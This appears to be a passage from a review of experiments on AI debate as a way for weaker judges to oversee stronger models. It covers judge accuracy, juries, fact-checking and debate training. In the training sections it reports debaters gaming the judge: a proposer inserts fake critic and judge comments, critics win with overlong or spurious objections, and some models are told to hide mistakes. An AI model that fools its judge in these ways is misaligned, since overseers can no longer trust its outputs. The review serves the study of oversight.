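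The five experiments collected 507 human judgments. When judges answered the same question before and after a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). In consultancies, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate result supports the claim that debate helps people correct their answers, but the comparison with consultancy is less clear. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with groups this small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could be chance. The debate group also started lower, which left it more room to improve.

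Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a different question about the same development. After the debate on US policy, for instance, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. A judge who has learned only that the policy restricted a market might still get this wrong, but one who now realises that supersonic airliners existed should find it easier.

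Accuracy was 50.56% on the question asked before the debate and 58.43% on the different question asked afterwards (p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues nevertheless write that debate's benefit "transfers across related subtopics". Their main reason is that final accuracy in this group was almost identical to the 57.6% in the group that answered the same question twice.

That reason is weak because the difference between the two groups was 0.8 points, with a confidence interval from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. Transfer could have been complete or largely absent. The interval for accuracy on the new question was 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

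The p-value of 1.0 doesn't show that transfer failed either. It is this high partly because the researchers adjusted it for multiple comparisons. The percentages imply that 52 of 89 judges answered the second question correctly. If all 89 had guessed, a result at least that far from half would occur about one time in seven. The experiment would have needed about 270 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 58%.

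Even a clear rise would have been hard to interpret, because judges answered different questions before and after the debate, and the later ones may have been easier. A better experiment would put the same later questions to people who had not read the debate. It would also ask everyone about the general belief again, because otherwise nobody can tell whether judges had dropped the false belief or had just learned a fact that happened to help.

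So there is no good evidence yet that winning a debate about one conclusion corrects the assumption behind it. A hospital manager might accept that 24 beds are too few after hearing about last winter's flu, then again assume that arrivals are independent when planning ambulance crews. If the assumption matters for later decisions, debating the assumption itself is safer.

### Model judges

Results varied more for model judges. Carro and colleagues tested some without giving them a belief. They told others to adopt the true general belief in half the cases and the false one in the other half, so those judges began near 50%.

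| Judge | Belief in the instructions | Accuracy before and after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 84.9% → 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 85.3% → 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 72.3% → 47.5% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | True or false | 50.3% → 60.1% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | True or false | 53.8% → 60.9% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True or false | 52.3% → 50.8% | No |

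The last row combines two opposite changes. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the true belief improved from 91.4% to 93.4%, while those with the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. After reading the same arguments, each group became more likely to give the answer that fit its belief. This looks like confirmation bias, but some judges may just have been playing their assigned role, since they had instructions both to answer from that perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

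Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. Without an assigned belief, most of the larger models already knew the right answers, so debate could add little. The small Gemma model lacked much of this knowledge but apparently could not evaluate the arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, likewise found that debate improved on consultancy only for judges above a certain capability level. A weaker judge may just repeat what the critic said.

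More capable judges also tend to be less biased, but some bias remains. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared models judging pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers changed the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, in 32% of cases and those of the stronger MiniMax models in 12% to 15%. Adding meaningless padding affected the small model about 55% of the time and the stronger ones about 13%. A dishonest debater trained against one of the stronger judges would have fewer errors to exploit, but might need only one. Kenton and colleagues found that models trained without an opponent do learn to fool the judge, and adding an opponent reduced this.

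### Can a jury fix a biased judge?

Carro and colleagues also looked at groups of judges. The majority vote of human judges was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges produced the highest figures, 45.8% and 65.3%. Of the human judges who had read a debate on the claim in question, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

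The gain from voting is about what arithmetic predicts. If three judges err independently and each is right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right 61% of the time. But voting makes a jury less accurate than a single judge on questions that most people get wrong, and a dishonest debater would look for those questions. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%.

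Larger juries therefore help against systematic errors only if the added judges have different biases, and copies of one model rarely do. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of Qwen3 judges in the same jury. By the formula for correlated evidence, seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.95), or 1.04, independent judges. For MiniMax juries the correlation was about 0.7, so seven judges are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent either.

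*SLMJury* (2026) tested how well juries of small models could judge whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and cost three times as much to run.

In experiments by Carro and colleagues, panels of seven different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they discussed the debate, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. One reason may be how judges in the minority behaved. In panels of three copies, a lone judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Mixed panels of three showed the reverse, with lone judges giving up the right answer 18.7% of the time and switching to it 25.8% of the time.

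This gives some support to the idea that diverse juries resist judge hacking. But the mixed panels differed both in their models and in the demographic personas the researchers had assigned, so either could account for the improvement. The debaters also argued for statements they had been given, so they could not search for a claim that a particular jury would get wrong, which is the case that worries Voudouris, Witte and Akata. Diversity is unlikely to help with mistakes that nearly everyone makes, such as inferring that strangers must arrive at a hospital independently.

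### When a little fact-checking makes things worse

In a small experiment from 2026, letting the judge check some of the debaters' claims led to more errors. The experimenter used a model to write descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B read the descriptions and debated each question three times. The judge could not see the descriptions but could ask a third copy whether the text supported a particular claim. This checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

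| Checks allowed | Dishonest side's wins, 70-billion-parameter judge | Dishonest side's wins, 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

With one check, the larger judge sided with the dishonest debater in 28 of 318 debates, up from six with no checks. The figure for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, but it suggests that thorough checking works.

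The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes. One was that the checker wrongly rejected true or nearly true claims by the honest debater. For example, one judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention a dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no" instead, which made the honest debater look like a liar. Wrong rejections like this accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

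The other cause was that the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took this as a reason to believe the debater's conclusion. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes were of this kind. In the hospital debate, Alice could say that the old ward averaged exactly 16 patients a day in both years. A check would confirm this, and the judge might trust her more, even though the average has no bearing on whether patients arrive independently.

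The wrong answers in this experiment were probably too easy to reject. The larger judge knew nothing about the fictional worlds and still picked the right side 98% of the time without checks. In the published example, the right answer contained specific details, such as a 60% loss of toll revenue, while the wrong one contained no figures. A judge could have done well by favouring the more detailed answer. If the wrong answers were more convincing, the judge would make more errors without checks, and a few checks might then help more than they hurt.

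A better-designed checker would give fewer faulty replies. Irrelevant confirmations are harder to prevent, because they occur even when the checker is working correctly. Before each check, the judge could write down how a "yes" and a "no" would change the verdict, and skip the check if neither would. This would help only if the judge can tell which facts matter. A judge who believes that strangers always arrive independently would still check the wrong ones.

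## Does debate make judges more accurate? The experiments

Researchers have tested whether debaters' arguments help judges more than they mislead them, using debates about stories, arithmetic, computer programs and visual puzzles. Debate made judges more accurate in some experiments but not in others. The results depend largely on what the judge could see, what the experimenters compared debate with and how they scored the verdicts.

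### What to measure

Most experiments report accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. If the judge has to choose between one true answer and one false one, the dishonest debater wins whenever the judge is wrong, so 80% accuracy means the dishonest debater wins 20% of the time.

Accuracy is less informative when a proposer offers a single answer that is usually right. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 74 of them work. Judge A accepts all 100, while Judge B accepts 55 of the working programs and 6 of the 26 faulty ones. Judge A is 74% accurate and Judge B is 75% accurate, even though Judge B rejects 20 faulty programs and Judge A rejects none.

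| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Extra reward for a working program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 74% | 0.43 | 0 |
| Judge B | 75% | 0.72 | 0.51 |

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to verdicts on right and wrong answers by averaging the F1 scores for the two groups. Judge B caught 20 faulty programs and made 25 mistakes overall, so its F1 score for faulty programs is 2 × 20 ÷ (2 × 20 + 25), or 0.62. The same calculation for working programs gives 0.81. Judge A caught no faulty programs, so its F1 score for them is zero.

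The last column is based on the agent score difference, which Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) proposed in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* to measure how far a method of oversight favours truth-telling over deception. If the proposer gets 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one, under Judge B it gets an average of 0.74 for a working program and 0.23 for a faulty one. Under Judge A it gets 1 for either, so training a model on Judge A's verdicts would not reward working programs over faulty ones, even though Judge A is right three quarters of the time.

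Accepting a wrong answer during training also does more harm than rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

Telling the truth may help a debater only because the debater believes what it is saying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 study of debates on subjective questions, found that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. The paper presents this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But a model that believed a false assumption would presumably be just as persuasive in defending it.

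### Finding quotations in a hidden story

Parrish and colleagues reported the first debates about written texts in two papers from 2022. They tried one turn of argument and then two on hard questions from QuALITY. Neither made judges more accurate, possibly because the debates were too short for people who could not consult the whole text.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave human debaters more room to argue and let the judge ask for further rounds. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in many of the failed consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent makes that harder because they can quote the missing passage. But the judges began with no strong opinions about the stories, and Michael and colleagues did not test whether debate would work on people with strong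 opinions.

Khan and colleagues used language models instead of people in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (2024). According to Quanta Magazine, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after debates between models optimised to persuade, and 54% of the time without a debate.

These experiments gave judges evidence that was fairly easy to assess. Every question had an answer in a text of limited length. When software certified a quotation, the judge knew the words were in the text and only had to decide what they meant. If a debater quoted misleadingly, the opponent could quote the next sentence. The debaters mainly helped by searching thousands of words for the relevant passages.

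A single passage seldom settles whether an assumption is true. A certified hospital record might prove that 31 patients came on a given Tuesday, but that count is consistent with both independent and clustered arrivals. To tell which is right, a judge has to weigh the whole pattern of counts, and a judge's success at reading quotations is little evidence of that skill.

A search for quotations also starts from a stated claim, but often the hard part of testing an assumption is noticing it. The story experiments gave the debaters two answers to argue about, so they did not measure whether debate helps with noticing assumptions.

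### When the judge can see everything

In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Each question had two possible answers. The judges were weaker language models than the debaters, but on most tasks they had the same information.

Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. The results against direct answering were mixed. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but not consistently otherwise. *Inference only debate experiments using math problems*, which compares its own results with these, reports that debate outperformed the unaided judge on the reasoning tasks for only one of four judge models. Its own test gave a similar result on school arithmetic problems, with 100 wrong answers and false proofs for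 the dishonest side to defend.

Debate's lead over consultancy comes partly from randomly assigning the answers that models defend. Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. In that setting, wrong answers convinced judges less often in debates than in consultancies, but judges were somewhat less accurate overall after debates. A strong model usually chooses the right answer, so a judge who trusts it will do well on average but will also accept nearly all of its mistakes. Someone auditing an assumption wants to catch those mistakes, and might reasonably prefer debate despite the lower accuracy.

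In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran debates with debaters and judges of varying strength on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge's performance rose with its general ability, while the debaters' performance stayed about constant. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a good overseer could stay effective against very persuasive models. But a more capable judge would also answer more of these questions correctly without any debate, so the rise may have little to do with the arguments. The experiment also assumed that both debaters would faithfully try to win.

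### Eight tests of proposer and critic

The most informative recent experiments on capability gaps are by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported an earlier attempt, in which debate did not meaningfully improve on consultancy when GPT-5-mini argued and GPT-5-nano judged, or when an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model argued and a 4-billion-parameter one judged.

In May they published results with Goyal for five pairs of mostly stronger models. In each pair, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. Three pairs were tested on 976 competitive programming problems. The other two were tested on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed a set of tests, and a puzzle solution counted as correct if it matched the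 hidden answer grid exactly. In June the team added problems from mathematics competitions.

The table gives the judge's macro-F1 when it saw only the proposed solution, when it also read the proposer's defence (consultancy), and when it read a full debate.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
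| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

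In the May experiments, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairs (counting 0.01 as one point) and had no detectable effect for the other two. The size of one gain depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the stronger Qwen judge did better after consultancies, and debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues consider the smaller figure more reliable, so they report gains of 7 to 16 points.

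The judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers. For the stronger Qwen pair, the published figures imply that the judge accepted about 61% of faulty programs after a consultancy and 33% after a debate, but about the same share of working programs in both cases. A program the judge approved was therefore about 81% likely to be correct after a consultancy and 89% after a debate.

On programming problems, two independent consultants were not significantly better than one for the stronger Qwen pair, and they made the weaker pair's judge worse. More computing power and more text therefore don't explain the gain from the critic. The critic seems to have helped by giving the judge something definite to check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

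In mathematics, debate's lead over consultancy overstates how much debate helped judges. Debate scored higher than consultancy for all three pairs, but consultancy made every judge less accurate than seeing the solution alone. The team read the transcripts and found that consultants had persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. For the gpt-oss pair, the judge was as accurate with debate as with the solution alone. The weaker Qwen judge was most accurate when it read no arguments. For the stronger Qwen pair, debate led consultancy by 15.5 points but the solution alone by only 4.9.

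### Did the scoring favour debate?

Julian Michael, who led the earlier experiments with human debaters, raised two objections in a comment on the June version. One was that macro-F1 might reward judges for accepting and rejecting answers equally often rather than for being right. If half the answers are correct, a judge who accepts a random half of them scores 0.50 and one who accepts a random 90% scores about 0.40, though both are right half the time. Because consultancy makes judges more likely to accept an answer, it could score lower than debate even if its judges were just as accurate.

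Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what random judges would score if they accepted programs as often as the real judges did. For the stronger Qwen pair, the random scores were 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. That one-point difference is too small to explain the 14-point gain. They also reported plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 percentage points for that pair on programs and by about 11 points for both pairs on puzzles. With only 120 puzzles, the true gain on puzzles could be anywhere from 4 or 5 points to almost 18.

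The choice of measure still changes how impressive some results look. In mathematics, the stronger Qwen judge's lead is 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 points in accuracy.

Michael's other objection was that a critic who is free to agree with the proposer isn't really an opponent, and that the procedure is closer to an elaborate grading system than to adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they also want to test the adversarial version. Their results show that a capable critic who is trying to be accurate can help a weaker judge, but the objection means they provide little evidence about a critic who knows an assumption is false and has a reason to defend it.

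### Does the judge check the critic or copy it?

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must test what the critic claims instead of summarising it.

The two pairs that did not benefit from debate stood out because their critics classified answers no better than the judges did alone. The gap in problem-solving ability between the stronger model and its judge does not explain the results. The stronger Qwen model solved 73.7% of the programming problems by itself and its judge solved 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points. The gap for the gpt-oss pair was 8.7 points, yet debate helped only one of these two judges. Being better at checking answers than at producing them does not explain the results either, because this was true of every stronger model, including those in the pairs that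 did not benefit.

To find out whether judges were checking, the team reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded how often the judge had worked something out for itself. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in 91% to 100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the weaker Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% in consultancies to 53% in debates. With a critic present, these two judges tended to report that the critic disagreed and do no further checking.

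Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show whether each matters separately. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are enough to support a hypothesis but not to establish a general law. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, and differences in overall ability could explain some of the pattern.

Some of their later evidence suggests that even the successful judges mostly followed the critic. In the three successful pairs, the judges scored within 3 points of the critics. When the critic was right, the stronger Qwen judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it classified correctly) of 0.875. When the critic was wrong, recall fell to 0.466. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the problems critics get wrong tend to be hard for judges too. But the June version concludes that the judges were probably in large part rubber-stamping,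 despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

A judge can do some calculations of its own and still adopt the critic's conclusion. If that happened, the condition about the critic's ability follows almost by arithmetic, because a judge that copies a better classifier improves by about the difference in their accuracy. The gain is real, but it depends on the critic being honest and competent, which the judge was supposed to make unnecessary. If a critic confidently approved the independence assumption in the hospital's plan, such a judge would probably accept it too.

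The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same developer, so they may share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues said they planned to test pairs from different model families.

They recommend checking both conditions before relying on debate for a new kind of task. A developer would measure how well the critic and the unaided judge each classify a sample of answers that experts have marked, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks anything.

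### One critique gave almost all the benefit

The team also removed every speech after the critic's opening one, so the judge saw only the proposed solution and a single critique. Removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs from May, the judge reached the same verdict with one critique as with the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. On programs, the stronger Qwen judge scored 0.846 with one critique and 0.833 with a full debate, and the Gemini judge scored 0.896 and 0.906.

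Asking for just one independent critique is therefore more efficient when someone wants a single verdict on an answer. Elasky and colleagues limit this advice to judging finished answers, because longer debates might still be useful in training.

The finding makes sense for programs and puzzles. If a critic says a program crashes on an empty list, the judge can trace what the program does with that input, and the proposer has little to add. A reply matters more when the objection is open to dispute. If a critic says the hospital's patients arrive in clusters, the judge also needs to hear the proposer's reply that the clusters only reflect a difference between seasons.

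The rebuttals in these experiments also differed from those in the theory of debate, where the protocols force each round to narrow the dispute. Experimenters usually let debaters argue however they like. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of this style. The speeches about programs and puzzles didn't have to narrow the dispute, so the fact that they didn't help is weak evidence against the theoretical protocols.

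### What these tasks leave out

Nearly all of these experiments score the verdict on a final answer, which can penalise a critic for being right about an assumption. Suppose a program works only if its input is already sorted, and all the tests use sorted lists. The program passes, so its ground-truth label is "correct", and a critic who points out the hidden assumption and rejects the program is scored as wrong.

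Conversely, a critic who rejects a program for making a sound assumption gets full credit if the program fails because of an arithmetic slip. A judge's accuracy on programs or puzzles therefore doesn't measure how often debate identifies false premises. The two rates could be similar, but nobody has measured both on the same debates.

Debaters did expose one set of bad assumptions by accident. While working with BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues noticed from arguments in the transcripts that there were mismatches between what some tasks asked for and what their tests checked. The benchmark's scoring relied on the hidden assumption that passing the tests meant doing the task. The team used the transcripts to build a corrected version of the benchmark. This result is encouraging, but people still had to read the arguments and decide which complaints were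 justified.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) already provides better material for testing premises. Its worked solutions come with annotations that identify specific errors in the reasoning. It also criticises earlier research for relying on tasks, such as school arithmetic, that are unlike the problems people will need help with. With such annotations, experimenters could ask the judge about a particular step and score the verdict on that step, whether or not the final answer was right.

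Experiments would need other labels to test whether an assumption was useful. An experimenter could correct the false premise, redo the calculation and see whether the conclusion changed by more than the stated purpose allows. For the hospital, correcting for clustering would change the number of beds but not the average cost. Debaters could then argue about whether the assumption was useful for each purpose, and the experimenter would already know both answers.

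It is harder to label whether the model used the assumption, because the written solution isn't enough to tell. Experimenters could build cases where they know the source of an answer, for example by putting the figure of 24 in only one of two copies of the hospital's documents. If the model recommends 24 beds only when the figure is there, it probably did the Poisson calculation after choosing its answer. The debaters would need to see both runs.

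## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Most experiments so far used models that were not trained to win debates. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, measured whether debate gives a weak judge better reward labels, but they did not train a model on those labels. Training could change the results because it makes whatever wins more common, including arguments that fool the judge.

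Suppose a debater defending false assumptions uses a trick, such as citing a theorem that doesn't exist, in 1% of its arguments. The judge accepts the assumption 90% of the time when the trick appears and 20% of the time otherwise, so it accepts about 21% of false assumptions overall. Suppose also that each round of training makes arguments more common in proportion to how often they win. The odds that an argument uses the trick then grow by a factor of 4.5 per round. After three rounds, the trick appears in 48% of arguments, and the judge accepts 54% of false assumptions. After five rounds, the judge accepts 86%. If the judge accepts 90% of true assumptions throughout, an auditor who is initially 50% confident in an assumption should become 81% confident when the judge accepts it before training, but only 51% confident when the judge accepts it after five rounds.

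The opponent is learning too, and might learn to expose the trick. Tests on untrained debaters cannot show which side will learn faster.

### An early result from self-play

Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate copies of itself (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Each side argued for an assigned answer about a story the judge could not see. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech and continued the debate from each one to the end. Training then favoured the version that left the judge, a modified GPT-4 Turbo, more confident in the model's side.

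The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before self-play. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the stories. Debaters who did well with the training judge did well with a different judge too (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

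Refutation added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after reading debates, 75% after reading speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, and 68% after reading a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from showing the judge evidence for both answers. The experiment provides little evidence that training will teach debaters to attack each other's weakest assumptions.

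### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. They trained a single model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems set aside for testing. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

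The proposer wrote a solution, the critic wrote one critique, and the two split the reward according to the judge's votes. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training without a critic. They also trained a model using a program that checked its answers against the correct ones and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Once training ends, only the proposer's first solution matters. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. The critic can lie, as long as the rewards still teach the proposer to solve problems correctly. An auditor who wants to learn from the critique itself needs more than a proposer that solves problems correctly.

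To find out whether training was spoiling the judge's verdicts, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Judge B in the last section accepted 55 of 74 working programs and 6 of 26 faulty ones, which gives an MCC of 0.46. Judge A accepted everything and scores 0 by convention. If the proposer's reward rises during training while the judge's MCC falls, the proposer is learning to fool the judge.

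### How much debate helped

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily, and the share of correct solutions peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

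Kenton and colleagues say that debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with correct answers. The calculation is

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 = 45%

Debate added about 21 correct solutions per 1,000 problems, a small difference that sounds large when expressed as a percentage of the gap. The percentage also depends heavily on the last row of the table, which comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have closed 37% of the gap, and if one point lower, 57%. The difference between the first two rows comes from comparing three runs without a critic to four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

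Comparing peak accuracy also favors training without a critic, because a developer needs correct answers to know when accuracy has peaked, and debate is meant for tasks where nobody has them. Someone training a model to write policy reports would see the reward go up and have no sign that the reports were getting worse. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider the lasting accuracy more important than the extra two points, which seems right.

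### A false assumption with and without a critic

One test problem concerns a boss who gives a secretary nine letters during the day, placing each on top of a pile. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. In how many different orders could the secretary type the remaining letters?

A proposer trained without a critic assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first. Any of the first seven letters might still be on the pile, so the proposer counted 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The judge repeated the false assumption in its summary and accepted the answer.

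The proposer had also filled its solution with made-up comments from a critic and a judge, including the phrase "Easy win". By the time training was 30% complete, such impersonation appeared about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In a run with a critic, the proposer had to minimise the product of two quantities that add up to 8, both made from ratios of the same three positive numbers. It found that the first quantity could not be below 3.62 and assumed that it could equal 3.62, giving a product of 15.86. The critic, limited to 100 words, explained that no three positive numbers make the first quantity equal 3.62. The judge checked this claim and ruled against the proposer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the assumption would have been good enough for a rough estimate but not for a competition problem.

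These transcripts show how a critic can expose a false assumption, but Kenton and colleagues picked them as illustrations and did not measure how often this happens.

### Right answers from false assumptions

The judge ruled only on the final answer, so an accurate judge would give the full reward to a proposer that reached the right answer through a false assumption, and nothing to a critic that exposed the assumption.

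This kind of training favours assumptions that lead to right answers on the training problems, so it tests whether they are useful more than whether they are true. For example, a model trained on thousands of questions about average hospital costs could assume that patients arrive independently and get the right figure nearly every time, so training would not discourage the assumption. The model might then make the same assumption when planning for surges, where it would lead to the wrong number of beds.

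Judging only the answer also makes the judge's job harder, because a judge who finds a false step still has to work out whether the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues recognise that this removes part of debate's theoretical advantage. In the problem about the product, the judge did not find the true minimum but concluded from the false step that the answer must be wrong. That conclusion was correct, but a judge who always reasoned this way would reject right answers with faulty explanations.

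### When the critic takes over

In preliminary runs, the critic had no length limit. Its critiques grew longer, and it soon won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. When the critic wins regardless of the solution, the proposer gets almost no reward for being right, so it has little to learn from.

The remedy was to limit the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each extra word, though it could still reason privately at any length. This kept the contest balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, a critic that hacks the judge is probably the normal result of debate training. They point out that the critic has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to a solution the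 proposer has already submitted.

Word limits also restrict honest critics. A hundred words may be too few to explain to a novice judge why a ward's uneven demand reflects outbreaks rather than a difference between seasons. The judge may then accept the false assumption even though the critic understood the problem.

Even with the limits, the critic rarely conceded late in training that a solution was correct, and it quibbled about the wording of the problem when it found no real mistake. It did both even when it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Such a critic would probably object even if an assumption were true, so its objection is not in itself evidence that the assumption is false. The auditor learns something only from how well the objection stands up to scrutiny.

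A separate experiment tested whether the critic could do better if its reward was based on the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. It was much slower to learn how to bring the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or too reluctant to change its mind. A critic may therefore recognise a bad solution without being able to persuade the judge.

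Giving the proposer a rebuttal helped when the judge was especially weak. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts were most reliable after a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable after a critique alone, and least reliable with no critic. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference. Similarly, later speeches made no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

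### Instructions to misbehave

Kenton and colleagues also instructed some proposers to hide a subtle mistake in each solution and reach a wrong final answer. At first the proposers mostly complied, sometimes clumsily. One wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, they began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems properly, and they eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as proposers with normal instructions.

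This also happened without a critic, so overcoming the instruction did not depend on debate. Right answers received more reward than wrong ones, and learning to give them was easier than learning to disguise mistakes. As in the main experiment, debate led to a somewhat higher peak and kept the judge reliable for longer.

In another test, the critic was instructed to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. With the weakened judge, the critic invented errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing them. The proposer still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues describe these tests as fairly mild, because a model can abandon an instruction in a prompt much more easily than a goal it has acquired through training.

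### Better answers from a worse judge

In concurrent 2026 work, Wells and colleagues also trained a proposer and critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse.

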